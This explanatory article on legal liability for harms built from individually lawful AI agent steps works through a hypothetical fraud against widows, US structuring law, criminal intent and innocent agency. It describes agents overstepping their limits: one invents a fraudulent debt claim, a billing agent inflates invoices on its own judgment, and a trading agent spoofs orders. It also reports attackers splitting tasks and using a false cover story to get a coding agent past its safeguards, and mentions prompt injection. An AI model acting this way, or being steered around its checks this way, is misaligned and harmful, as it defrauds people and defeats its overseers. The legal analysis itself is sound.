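# Legal accountability for harms assembled from individually lawful AI agent actions

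## How an agent can cause harm through steps that are each lawful

Legal accountability for AI agents concerns who is liable, under criminal or civil law, when software acting for a person causes harm. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps with tools such as a browser, email or payments. In the simplest cases, one step is itself wrongful, such as sending a threat. In other cases, a user makes a series of lawful requests and the agent lawfully fulfils each one, but together the results defraud or injure someone, or make it possible to break into a computer system. The user who gave the instructions, the deployer that ran the agent, and the developer that built the model might then be liable.

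Lawyers disagree about how well existing law covers such harm. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm that nobody answers for because nobody fully controlled the machine. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps remain, especially for developers. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, are more confident, endorsing a Stanford white paper arguing that an agent's autonomy should not by itself create a gap. Much depends on the facts of each case, above all what each party intended, could see and could stop.

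### The agent and the three parties

In Krook's example, a chatbot tells its user which train to take from Paris to London, while an agent books the ticket. The model at the agent's core only produces output such as text, and software called scaffolding connects that output to web browsers, databases and other tools. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for agents, stresses that nobody programs the agent's steps in advance. The user can give a broad goal, and the agent works out the steps, which might be different on another day.

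The user is the person or business that gives the agent its instructions. Users know their own purpose, which nobody else can observe directly, and what they do away from the agent, such as making phone calls. They can stop at any moment.

The deployer is the company that runs the agent as a service, chooses its tools and sets its limits. It can normally see the user's account, the requests and a log of what the agent did with each tool, and it can suspend the account. It cannot see what the user does offline.

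The developer is the company that trained the underlying model and supplies it to deployers or the public. Krook calls it a third person in the room, because ordinary agency has two parties, such as a landlord and an estate agent, while an AI agent follows the user's instructions within limits set by the developer. When another company runs the agent, the developer may see only the text that goes into and comes out of the model. It can train the model to refuse some requests or cut off the deployer, but cutting off the deployer also stops the agents of all its other customers.

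Srinivasan (2026) observes that current debate assumes a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, and that the EU AI Act's similar division into providers and deployers fits poorly when an agent does things its designers never considered. Real supply chains are also longer. Interface lists separate firms that may collect the data, train the model, adapt it, write the scaffolding and design the interface, which makes it hard to prove that any one firm's conduct led to the harm (the "many hands" problem). The injured person may not even know that an agent was involved.

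### An espionage campaign made of small tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used the agent to target roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. It split the work into small tasks that looked innocent and withheld the context that would have shown the agent their purpose.

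Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. At the peak, the agent made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Anthropic was both developer and deployer in this campaign, so it could see the traffic and close the accounts, but it notes that it can see only the use of its own models. The campaign also differs from a case in which every step is lawful. Some of the tasks given to the agent seemed harmless but were crimes in themselves, because entering another organisation's systems without permission and copying its data is an offence as soon as it happens.

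### The condolence-letter case

In a hypothetical case, a user sends an assistant agent 60 requests over 30 days. The agent registers a company, rents a mailbox, builds a website, compiles a list of recently widowed homeowners from public notices, and sends them condolence letters. An honest firm that helps bereaved people with paperwork might do all of these things. The user then telephones the recipients and falsely tells them that their late husband or wife left a debt secured on the house, which the company can settle for $30,000. Forty people pay, losing $1.2 million in total.

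On day 18 the deployer's monitor flags the account, and nobody acts. By then ten victims have paid a total of $300,000. Another thirty pay $900,000 afterwards, so three-quarters of the loss comes after the alert. Suspending the account might not have prevented all of the later loss, because a user who already had the list and had letters in the post could have kept telephoning without the agent.

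The developer sees only model traffic, which it keeps for 30 days. It therefore deletes the traffic from day 1 at about the time the scheme ends, and has none left after day 60. A victim who first consults a lawyer in the third month will be too late to obtain any of it from the developer.

The facts have three variants, which differ in where the bad intention lies:

- **Variant A.** The user intends the fraud from the start and uses the agent to prepare it.
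- **Variant B.** The user asks only to raise money quickly. The agent chooses widowed homeowners as the targets and writes the false claim about the debt. The user reads it out over the telephone and does not know that it is false.
- **Variant C.** An outsider steers another person's agent through text that it reads, such as a web page or an email (engineers call this prompt injection). The agent prepares the scheme on the account holder's account, and the outsider makes the calls and takes the money.

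| Party | Days 1 to 17 | From day 18 | What the party could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, variant A | Knows the plan and the lie | No change | The whole scheme |
| User, variant B | Knows the goal and the script, and believes the script | No change | The calls, by checking the claim first |
| Account holder, variant C | Knows only their own requests | No change | The agent, on noticing work they never ordered |
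| Outsider, variant C | Knows the plan and the lie | No change | The whole scheme |
| Deployer, all variants | Holds the requests and tool logs; hears no calls | Also holds an alert, on which nobody acts | The agent's work, but not the calls |
| Developer, all variants | Holds model traffic, each item for 30 days | No change; does not see the alert | The model's answers, but not the calls |

Anyone trying to detect the fraud from the requests would look for cumulative intent, which is a purpose that a reader can infer from a series of requests but not from any single one. In variant A, even the full series is ambiguous, because the lie is told only over the telephone. The user in variant B is the least blameworthy of the people making calls, yet this is the only variant in which the false claim appears in the deployer's logs and the developer's traffic, because the agent wrote it. How often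 a monitor would catch either pattern, and how many honest customers it would flag, are empirical questions.

### Guilty act and guilty mind

A crime generally requires a prohibited act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*) at the same time. In *Mens Rea*, an overview for the US Congress, Foster (2021) traces this principle back perhaps a thousand years. It makes the condolence-letter case hard to prosecute. Because the agent's steps look innocent one at a time, a prosecutor has to find the criminal act in the telephone calls or in the scheme as a whole, and the guilty mind in a human being or a company.

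The Model Penal Code, a model statute of 1962 that many American states have drawn on, reduced nearly eighty loose terms for guilty minds to a short ranked scale. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* decision of 2021 ranks the same four states of mind, from most to least blameworthy. For a harmful result such as the victims' loss, the Code defines them as follows:

1. Purpose: causing the result is the person's conscious object. The user in variant A wants the recipients to believe the lie and pay.
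2. Knowledge: the person is practically certain that the result will follow, whether or not they want it.
3. Recklessness: the person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it. An employee of the deployer who read the alert, thought fraud a serious possibility and closed the file might fit here.
4. Negligence: the person is unaware of such a risk but should have seen it, and the failure is a gross departure from reasonable care. A user in variant B who never asked where the story of the debt came from might fit here.

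Below these comes strict liability, which needs no guilty mind at all. American courts confine it mostly to regulatory offences.

The Code also applies the scale separately to each part of an offence: the conduct, the surrounding circumstances and the result. In Variant B, the user means to make the calls and receive the money but does not know that the statement is false, so an offence that requires knowledge of that circumstance is not made out. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. Foster reports the complaint that the line is unclear between a "high probability", which amounts to knowledge, and a "substantial risk", which amounts only to recklessness. Anyone at the deployer who read the day-18 alert would be close to that line.

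Federal criminal law never adopted the Code's scheme as a whole. A national commission set up in 1966 counted 78 terms for mental states in the main federal criminal title. When a statute doesn't specify a mental state, federal courts usually presume that it requires a guilty mind, typically at least knowledge of the facts that make the conduct wrongful. Negligence is seldom enough for a federal crime, so a deployer that was merely careless faces much less risk from federal prosecution than from victims' lawsuits.

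### Principals, helpers and civil claims

Criminal law separates the principal, who commits the offence, from those who help with it or agree to it. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practitioners, explains that most ordinary American offences require the principal to act knowingly, while a helper must generally want the crime to succeed. Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime and the intent that someone carry it out. A prosecutor therefore usually has to prove a more definite intention against people further from the act, who in the condolence-letter case are the deployer and the developer.

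English law also punishes helpers as principals. According to Krook, the helper must intentionally assist or encourage the offence and must know the facts that make the principal's conduct criminal. The helper can be guilty even if no court convicts the principal. A person can also count as the principal without performing the act, by using an "innocent agent" who carries out the crime without knowing it.

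A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation, even from someone they have no contract with. The most common tort is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm that is less serious than criminal negligence. According to Interface, the claimant generally has to prove both the lack of care and that it caused the loss. Under strict liability in tort, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but this usually applies only to abnormally dangerous activities.

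Criminal and civil law also require different amounts of proof. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most American civil cases, the claimant needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. The U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed that default in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), reasoning that it lets the two sides bear the risk of error about equally. English civil courts apply much the same test, called the "balance of probabilities". A jury could therefore have reasonable doubt about the user's plan after seeing the 60 requests, while the forty victims could still win a $1.2 million judgment on the same evidence. In variant B, where the user may have committed no crime, a civil claim could be the victims' only remedy.

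### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

The law does not allow anyone to sue or prosecute the agent itself, although doing so would avoid the search for a human culprit. Krook gives three reasons: an AI system is not a legal person, it cannot "act" in the legal sense, and it has no mind that could be guilty. Courts treat it as software or property. It also has no money to pay damages, and prison would not punish it.

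A company has no mind either, but it can be a defendant because, unlike an AI agent, it is a legal person, the law treats certain acts and knowledge of its employees as its own (the rule of imputation), and the law can reach its assets. *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025), as filed, defined "person" to include a corporation, firm, company or association and to exclude artificial intelligence, algorithms, programs, computer hardware and machines of any type. The exclusion of AI became law in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page for the 2025 bill. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) goes further and forbids every governmental entity in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, which it lists alongside land, weather and plants.

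*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that had passed or considered such laws by June 2026. The article criticises the laws for settling the question permanently, with no expiry date or scientific review, but accepts the concern that companies would otherwise shift the blame for accidents onto their software.

Srinivasan reports that since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In variant B, neither the user nor either company could escape a California claim by arguing that the agent thought of the widows by itself. The victims would still have to prove the rest of their case against each defendant.

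## Offences that treat a series of lawful acts as one wrong

A prosecutor faced with the sixty requests in the condolence-letter case would first check whether an existing offence treats such a series as one wrong. Several do, and the purest example is structuring, a banking offence that consists of splitting a transaction into smaller ones to avoid a legal reporting threshold. The depositor can go to prison even if each deposit is lawful on its own and the money was honestly earned.

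### The cash report and the rule that adds up deposits

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires American banks to file a currency transaction report with the Treasury for any cash transaction above $10,000.

People could avoid this by bringing the cash in smaller amounts, but the regulations partly prevent that by requiring banks to add the amounts together. Under eCFR's *Aggregation*, a section of the federal regulations, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in or out on one business day. All of a bank's branches count as one bank, and weekend and holiday deposits count towards the next business day. In Justia's *United States v. Abair* (2014), a woman had sold a flat in Moscow to buy a house in Indiana and was moving the money through cash machines, depositing between $6,400 and $9,800 at a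 time. Her bank posted a Saturday deposit together with one from the Tuesday after a public holiday, which took her total over $10,000.

Aggregation requires no guilty mind, but its scope is narrow. A bank need not add a customer's cash from Monday to cash from Tuesday, or to cash the customer deposited at another bank. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013) sets a wider rule for ordinary businesses, which must report cash above that sum received in one transaction or in two or more related ones. If a victim in the condolence-letter case paid the $30,000 in four cash instalments of $7,500, the user's company would have to report the payments.

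Congress created a crime in 1986 to cover the splitting that aggregation misses. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, usually cited as 31 U.S.C. § 5324, forbids structuring a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the report, helping someone else do so, or attempting it. The maximum sentence is five years, or ten if the person breaks another federal law at the same time or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. According to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance from the council that coordinates American bank examiners, the definition of structuring covers any amounts, at any number of banks, over any number of days, even if the cash never exceeds $10,000 at one bank on one day.

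### Three deposits of $9,500

Suppose a shop owner, who knows about the report, has $28,500 in cash and pays it in as three deposits of $9,500.

| When, where and why | Must a bank report it? | Is it structuring? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday at one bank, to prevent a report | No | Yes |
| All on Monday at three branches of one bank, to prevent a report | Yes, if the bank knows that one customer made them | Yes, although the plan failed |
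| All on Monday at three different banks, to prevent a report | No | Yes |
| Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday at one bank, because the shop's insurance covers only $10,000 of cash in transit | No | No |

The deposits in the top and bottom rows would look identical on a bank statement, and only the owner's purpose determines which set is a felony.

The source of the money makes no difference to guilt. FinCEN's *Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring, No Illicit Origin of Funds Alleged*, a case note from the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, describes a conviction based on two transactions in a single day, in which prosecutors never alleged that the cash came from crime. In *Davenport*, cited in *United States v. Peterson*, a federal appeal court treated the structuring as a single offence however many deposits it involved, so the shop owner above would face one charge, not three.

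In the condolence-letter case, this offence would matter only if the user handled cash. Taking out the $1.2 million in amounts of no more than $9,500 would require at least 127 withdrawals. Doing so to prevent reports would be structuring, in addition to the fraud, and would carry the ten-year maximum sentence. The sixty requests to the agent fall outside § 5324.

English law has no equivalent offence, because English banks report transactions they find suspicious, rather than every transaction above a fixed sum. From July 2027, the EU will cap cash payments to businesses at €10,000 and count linked payments together, so nobody will have to prove why a customer split them.

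### *Ratzlaf* and what the depositor must know

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned Waldemar Ratzlaf, who ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. The casino was willing to take a cashier's cheque instead, and it lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought cheques for less than $10,000 each, all from different banks. He admitted that he did this to avoid the reports. The government did not argue that he had obtained the cash unlawfully.

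At the time, the penalty applied only to a person "willfully violating" the ban. The Court therefore held, by five votes to four, that the prosecutor had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the reports and meant to avoid them. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that splitting cash was "not inevitably nefarious". A business owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that the bank's reports would attract burglars, or want to hide money from a former spouse. Ginsburg also cited an 1873 decision about a stamp duty on cheques of $20 or more, in which the Court accepted that a person could lawfully write two $10 cheques instead.

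Justice Blackmun, dissenting, found nothing innocuous about splitting up tens of thousands of dollars to avoid triggering a bank's duty to report. He also pointed out that anyone convicted of structuring must already know the government regulates cash transactions, and so can hardly complain of a lack of warning.

After *Ratzlaf*, the government had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted flooded the courts with petitions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors. Congress sided with the dissent within the year and removed the willfulness requirement from § 5324, effective 23 September 1994. According to TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the official watchdog for the US tax service, prosecutors must now prove that the person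 carried out acts of structuring, knew that banks must report cash above $10,000, and intended to evade that report. Not knowing that structuring is a crime is no longer a defence.

The amendment made several people in Ginsburg's examples criminals. The owner who wants to avoid an audit commits a felony because she is trying to prevent the report. So does the person who thinks the report might lead burglars to the house, however sympathetic the motive. But a person who splits deposits for fear of being robbed on the way to the bank is innocent, because they would do the same if no report were required.

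### Whether the thresholds still stand

The $10,000 figure dates from the 1970s and was still in the regulations in August 2026, but it may be raised. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reported that members of Congress were pushing the Treasury in July to raise it. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that the department was considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The *STREAMLINE Act*, a bill in Congress, would set the figure at $30,000. The shop owner's $28,500 would then fall below the threshold even as a single deposit, and splitting it would no longer be an offence, because there would be no report to evade.

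Some places have a much lower limit. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes an order that requires certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. A separate $3,000 threshold for keeping records of funds transfers also remains in place. *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (EconoTimes, November 2026) reported that regulators had dropped a plan to cut it to $250 for some cross-border transfers.

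### Fraud as a scheme

The federal offences of mail fraud and wire fraud fit the condolence-letter case much better. They punish a scheme to obtain money by lying about something important, once the schemer uses the mail or an interstate wire, such as a phone call or an internet message, to carry it out. The mailing itself can be honest. In *Schmuck v. United States* (1989), a car distributor rolled back the odometers of used cars and sold them to dealers who didn't know he had done so. When the dealers resold the cars, they mailed routine title forms to the state. The Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold the distributor's mail fraud convictions based on those mailings, because the scheme could not have continued unless the titles were transferred smoothly.

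In variant A, each condolence letter is a mailing of this kind. Each of the user's sixty requests might also count as a wire, if it crossed a state line to reach the agent. The crime is complete as soon as the user, already intending to lie about the debts, causes the first letter to go out, even if nobody has yet received a phone call or paid. A structured series is one offence, but prosecutors can charge each mailing or wire in a fraud separately, with a maximum of twenty years on each count.

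The difficulty is proving when the intention began. If the user had set out to run an honest service for the bereaved and only thought of the lie on day 20, the earlier letters would not be part of any fraud. In variant B, no human intends to defraud anyone, and in variant C only the outsider does.

An English prosecutor would not need to prove a scheme or a mailing. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits an offence by dishonestly making a false representation, knowing that it is or might be untrue, in order to gain money or cause a loss. In variant A, the charge would therefore most naturally concern the telephone calls, with the agent's work as evidence of planning. Because it is enough to know that the representation might be untrue, a user in variant B who suspected that the script was wrong and dishonestly read it out anyway could be guilty in England.

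### Stalking as a course of conduct

Stalking laws also treat a series of acts as a single crime. Suppose someone asks an agent to find out when a former partner goes to the gym, then to book the next table at the restaurant where they are having dinner, then to send flowers to their new address. Each request is lawful on its own. Federal law defines a "course of conduct" as two or more acts that show a continuing purpose. It makes it a crime to use the mail or the internet for a course of conduct that causes serious fear or substantial emotional distress. The prosecutor must also prove that the defendant intended to harm, harass or intimidate the victim, or to watch them with one of those aims.

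The condolence-letter case lacks that intent. The letter and call to each victim share a single purpose, which is to get money. A stalking charge would become more plausible if a widow refused to pay and the user then rang her repeatedly and threatened to take the house.

England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 comes closer. For harassment of two or more people, one contact with each is enough if the caller intends to persuade someone to do something they have no obligation to do, such as paying a debt that doesn't exist. The prosecutor would still have to show that the calls amounted to harassment. English courts reserve that word for oppressive conduct, and a single polite, plausible call about a debt may not qualify.

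### Attempt

If the police had caught the user in variant A before the first letter went out, the charge might be attempt. Under the Model Penal Code, and in most federal courts, a person attempts a crime by intending to commit it and taking a "substantial step" towards it. The step can be lawful, but it must strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose. The Code's examples include searching for the intended victim and scouting the place where the crime is to happen.

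An honest firm would need the same list of recently widowed homeowners as a fraudster searching for victims, so compiling the list is weak evidence of criminal purpose by itself. If the police also found a saved script about invented debts, the list would probably become a substantial step. No general federal law covers attempts, but a specific provision punishes attempted mail or wire fraud as severely as the completed crime, and the ban on structuring has its own attempt clause.

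An attempt begins later in English law, because the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". The courts have sometimes applied this test strictly. In *R v Geddes* (1996), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had been in a school with a knife, rope and tape, because he had not yet approached any pupil. Registering a company and building a website would very likely be mere preparation too. The Fraud Act fills much of this gap by making it an offence to possess or make articles for use in fraud, including electronic data. The list of widows could count as such an article if the prosecutor can prove it was intended for use in fraud.

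Lawful acts can also further a conspiracy, but that needs an agreement with someone else.

### Drafting a structuring offence for AI requests

None of these offences punishes splitting requests as such, and there is some reason to want one that does. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign divided its work to hide the purpose of the tasks from Claude Code, much as a depositor divides cash to hide the total from the Treasury.

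Structuring is workable as a crime because Congress set a dollar threshold and required a report above it, so it is clear what the depositor was trying to evade. AI use has no equivalent threshold or report. A person who splits up requests is evading a refusal or an alert, which each company designs for itself, keeps partly secret and can change at any time.

A law modelled on § 5324 would need to supply what is missing. Its elements might be:

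1. **Rule.** A published law requires deployers to refuse or report a defined kind of task.
2. **Division.** The defendant divides one such task into two or more requests, to one or more AI agents.
3. **Knowledge.** The defendant knows about the rule.
4. **Purpose.** The defendant divides the task in order to keep the rule from applying.
5. **Further crime.** The defendant intends to use the results to commit a listed crime, such as fraud, violence or computer intrusion.

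Section 5324 has no further-crime element and applies even to lawfully obtained money. Without that element, the new offence would expose to prosecution a historian of poisoning who splits up a question because an over-cautious model refuses to answer it whole. But the element also makes the offence much less useful. The user in variant A is already guilty of mail fraud, so the new law would only add another charge. It would mainly extend liability to people who have begun splitting requests with a crime in mind but have not yet taken a substantial step towards it, and their purpose is usually the hardest to prove.

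Vagueness is a more serious problem. American courts strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it leaves the police free to enforce it as they please. Three deposits of $9,500 plainly add up to $28,500, but sixty requests have no such definite total. Setting up the condolence business could be one task or six, and a court would also have to decide whether requests a month apart belong together. The agent makes this worse because it is designed to divide a goal into steps. A user who asks for a complete business in one sentence will set off dozens of actions, while a careful user who wants to check each stage will send dozens of requests. The purpose element would help, since courts are more forgiving of unclear laws that require intent, but it wouldn't define what counts as one task.

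Fair notice depends heavily on the rule element. The *Ratzlaf* majority said it would have resolved any ambiguity in the defendant's favour, because people are entitled to fair warning of what the criminal law forbids. Blackmun answered that someone who knows about the report has been warned. His answer would apply to AI if the rule were a published law, but not if it were a company's filter or terms of service. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It refused to read the main federal computer-crime statute as covering every breach of a computer-use policy, partly because that reading would make criminals of millions of otherwise law-abiding people.

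A legislature could instead create a threshold, for instance by requiring deployers to report any request to compile contact details for more than 500 private individuals. Asking for several batches of 499 to avoid the report would then closely resemble structuring. But the fraud in the condolence-letter case needed only forty people to pay, so its list could easily have fewer than 500 names, while charities and mail-order firms would trigger reports constantly. And if an agent split a list into batches of 499 without being told to, no human would have had the purpose the offence requires.

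### Splitting is not proof of purpose

The most common mistake with structuring is to assume that a customer who splits up cash deposits is doing so to evade reporting requirements. The FFIEC tells banks that if a customer deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday, they should look into the account's history and not assume that structuring has occurred.

A pattern can still be good evidence of intent. The Second Circuit's *United States of America, Appellant, v. William Macpherson* (2005) concerned a man who split a quarter of a million dollars into 32 cash transactions, each below $10,000. The court held, in a passage quoted in a later opinion on FindLaw, that such a pattern may by itself allow a rational jury to infer that the defendant knew of the report and intended to evade it. The jury does not have to draw that inference, and some patterns are too weak to support it.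 In a case summarised in Justia's *United States v. Taylor* (2016), the same court upheld a cocaine conspiracy conviction but threw out seven structuring convictions for lack of evidence. The woman who sold the Moscow flat also won her appeal. According to ISBA's *U.S. v. Abair* (2014), the prosecutor had no good-faith basis for questioning her about supposed lies on tax and student-aid forms, and the error mattered because her credibility was crucial to the question of intent.

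The US Internal Revenue Service seized money from people suspected of structuring, mostly through civil forfeiture, which does not require a conviction. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration examined a sample of these investigations from 2012 to 2015. It could trace the money in 278 of them, and in 91 percent of those the money was legal, often coming from businesses such as restaurants, jewellers and petrol stations. Investigators relied mainly on patterns of transactions, and 210 of the 229 interviews that the auditors reviewed took place after the seizure.

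Those interviews gave a much more mixed picture than the bank records. In 141 of them, about six in ten, the owner both knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted keeping transactions under $10,000 on purpose. In 59, the owner did not know about the form at all, which would defeat a structuring charge. Owners gave reasonable explanations in 54 cases, including limits in their insurance policies, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered them. These figures don't give the number of innocent people, since owners had a strong reason to deny knowledge and a seizure needs far less proof than a conviction. But they suggest that the pattern of transactions was a poor substitute for interviewing the owners. The government kept $17.1 million in 231 cases that showed no sign of tax evasion or any crime other than the alleged structuring.

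Congress responded in 2019 by limiting when the tax service can seize money for structuring. Under the current U.S. Code, it can do so only if the money came from an illegal source or the person split it to conceal some other crime. The criminal offence still covers legally obtained money, but Congress in effect added a further-crime element for these seizures after decades without one. Anyone drafting an AI offence has good reason to include that element from the start.

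The risk of error would be greater with AI requests than with cash. A run of deposits at $9,500 falls just below a known reporting threshold, and few honest business practices produce that pattern. No such threshold exists for the sixty requests in the condolence-letter case, so a prosecutor in variant A would need evidence from outside the series, such as recordings of the calls, a draft of the false claim, or proof that the company never helped any client with paperwork.

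## The user who directs the agent

In variant A of the condolence-letter case, the user personally tells the lie by telephone, so a prosecutor can charge the calls without any special doctrine. The agent sent the letters, however, and if it had also made the calls with a synthetic voice, the user would only have typed requests. Under an old rule, a person who arranges a crime in this way is guilty of committing it.

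### Committing a crime through an instrument

In *R v Saunders and Archer*, a sixteenth-century English case that Krook retells, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child. His wife had committed no crime, because she did not know about the poison. She was an innocent agent, and the law treated her act as his.

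An honest mistake protects the go-between in the same way. In *R v Cogan and Leak* (1976), a husband led a friend to believe that his wife consented to intercourse when she did not. The Court of Appeal quashed the friend's conviction for rape and upheld the husband's.

Under a US federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), a person who willfully causes an act to be done is punishable as a principal if the act would be a federal offence when "directly performed by him or another". The prosecutor must still prove the guilty mind that the offence requires, but only in the person who caused the act. The go-between need not be guilty of anything, and the statute's wording does not require it to be human.

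A person can legally cause an act without controlling every step of it. In *Pereira v. United States* (1954), two men cheated a wealthy widow, and one of them gave a Texas bank a cheque that had to go to California for payment, which the bank then mailed. The Supreme Court held, under similar wording in the mail fraud statute, that the man had caused the mailing because he could foresee that the bank would use the mail. A user who asks an agent to send condolence letters is much more directly connected to the mailing than he was.

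The treaty that governs the International Criminal Court covers anyone who commits a crime "through another person", whether or not that other person is criminally responsible. Some scholars would apply this to AI weapons, treating the weapon as the innocent other person. Coco (2026) disagrees in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, because an AI system is not a person and is an instrument rather than something used "like an instrument". Coco would treat the human as the direct perpetrator, as if they had pulled a trigger, but accepts that the choice has little practical effect because the human is a perpetrator either way.

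Coco's view also suits ordinary fraud. A user whose agent posts a letter has posted it with a machine.

### Inferring purpose from the requests in variant A

Variant A is legally easy because one person forms the plan, tells the lie and takes the money. The harder part is proving that this person meant to defraud, and when the intention began. Just Security notes that prosecutors can prove a state of mind with circumstantial evidence, which here would include the order, timing and wording of the sixty requests.

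The user's requests to the agent can show what the business was for. An honest bereavement service has to decide what it will do for clients and what it will charge. If the user asked for names, letters and a mailbox but never for a price list or a client agreement, a jury could infer there was no service to sell.

Timing helps to show when the user formed the intention to defraud, and therefore which letters belong to the fraud. Suppose that an hour after the first $30,000 arrived, the user asked for another batch of names and for letters in the same wording as before. That request would be good evidence that the letters sent from then on served the fraud, but weaker evidence about the letters already sent.

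The wording of a user's requests may reveal the most about their intent, especially after a refusal. A user who splits a refused request into three harmless-looking pieces and sends it again has shown that they understood the objection. A false cover story is stronger evidence, because people with an honest purpose seldom need to lie to an agent about it, although some do so to get around an over-cautious filter. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign posed as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing, according to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*.

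A harmless question can also look suspicious when read alongside others. Krook cites the soldier who blew up a Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas in January 2025. The soldier had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Many families have the same question about fireworks. A jury that already knows what harm followed may see a plan in an innocent defendant's unrelated requests.

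All of this depends on someone keeping the logs. Krook cites a court order in the *New York Times*'s suit against Microsoft and OpenAI to show that a judge can require a company to preserve chat records. To save the developer's copy of a request in the condolence-letter case, such an order would have to reach the developer within 30 days of the date the request was made.

An agent might also commit a worse crime than its user wanted. Suppose the user in variant A asked only for letters, and the agent also opened credit accounts in the widows' names. Krook relies on a 1985 decision, *Chan Wing-siu*, to suggest that the user would be responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), and an English jury may now treat foresight only as evidence that a helper intended the further crime. In a federal court,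 § 2(b) would similarly require proof that the user willfully caused the accounts to be opened.

### A lawful goal and an unlawful method

In variant B, the user asks only to raise money quickly, and the agent invents the debt. This reverses the usual roles in the innocent-agent doctrine, because the user who reads out the script is the innocent agent. Guilt would normally pass to whoever wrote the script, but a model wrote it, and the law does not regard a model as having a mind.

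Peterson and Nolette, in an article on Mondaq, describe a similar problem in a hypothetical hospital. The hospital is short of money and uses an agent to assign billing codes to treatments and invoice the federal government. The agent's instructions are to maximise receipts and avoid breaking the law. After several months, the agent determines that the hospital will not survive without more income and begins assigning false codes that inflate the bills.

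A human clerk who did this would commit health care fraud, which carries up to ten years in prison but requires the defendant to act "knowingly and willfully". Nobody at the hospital acted that way. At worst, the staff negligently failed to catch the false codes, which is not enough for this offence. Due process also generally prevents a court from imprisoning a manager just for being in charge. The hospital is hard to convict too, because no employee had criminal intent and a company's intent normally has to come from particular employees.

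In Peterson and Nolette's second example, a trading firm's agent learned from a copy of the U.S. Code that predates the 2010 ban on "spoofing". Spoofing means placing orders to move the price while intending to cancel them. The agent treats it as legal and does it constantly. The firm had programmed the agent not to violate the securities laws, and nobody there knew that its copy of the Code was out of date.

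These examples are persuasive for the first false invoice or spoofed order, but less so for later ones. Once a billing manager understands that the codes are false and lets the agent send the next batch, the hospital has an employee with knowledge. Coco similarly argues that a person can be a perpetrator by omission if they realise that an AI system is acting unlawfully, have a duty to stop it and deliberately leave it running.

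The same thing could happen quickly to the user in variant B, who is innocent only while they genuinely believe the script. Forty people pay $30,000 each to settle debts, so lenders should be waiting for the money. A user who kept all $1.2 million and never asked whom to pay would struggle to persuade a jury that they believed the script. It would also be hard for them to keep believing it after several widows had insisted that there was no loan.

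Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to turn to civil statutes in the meantime. They suggest that legislatures could lower the mental state required for some crimes to negligence, or extend the "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, under which an officer can be convicted of a food or drug misdemeanour without a guilty mind. Extending the doctrine to agents would fill the gap by convicting people who had not knowingly done anything wrong, which is much easier to defend when the penalty is a fine than when it is a ten-year sentence.

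### The Hugging Face break-in

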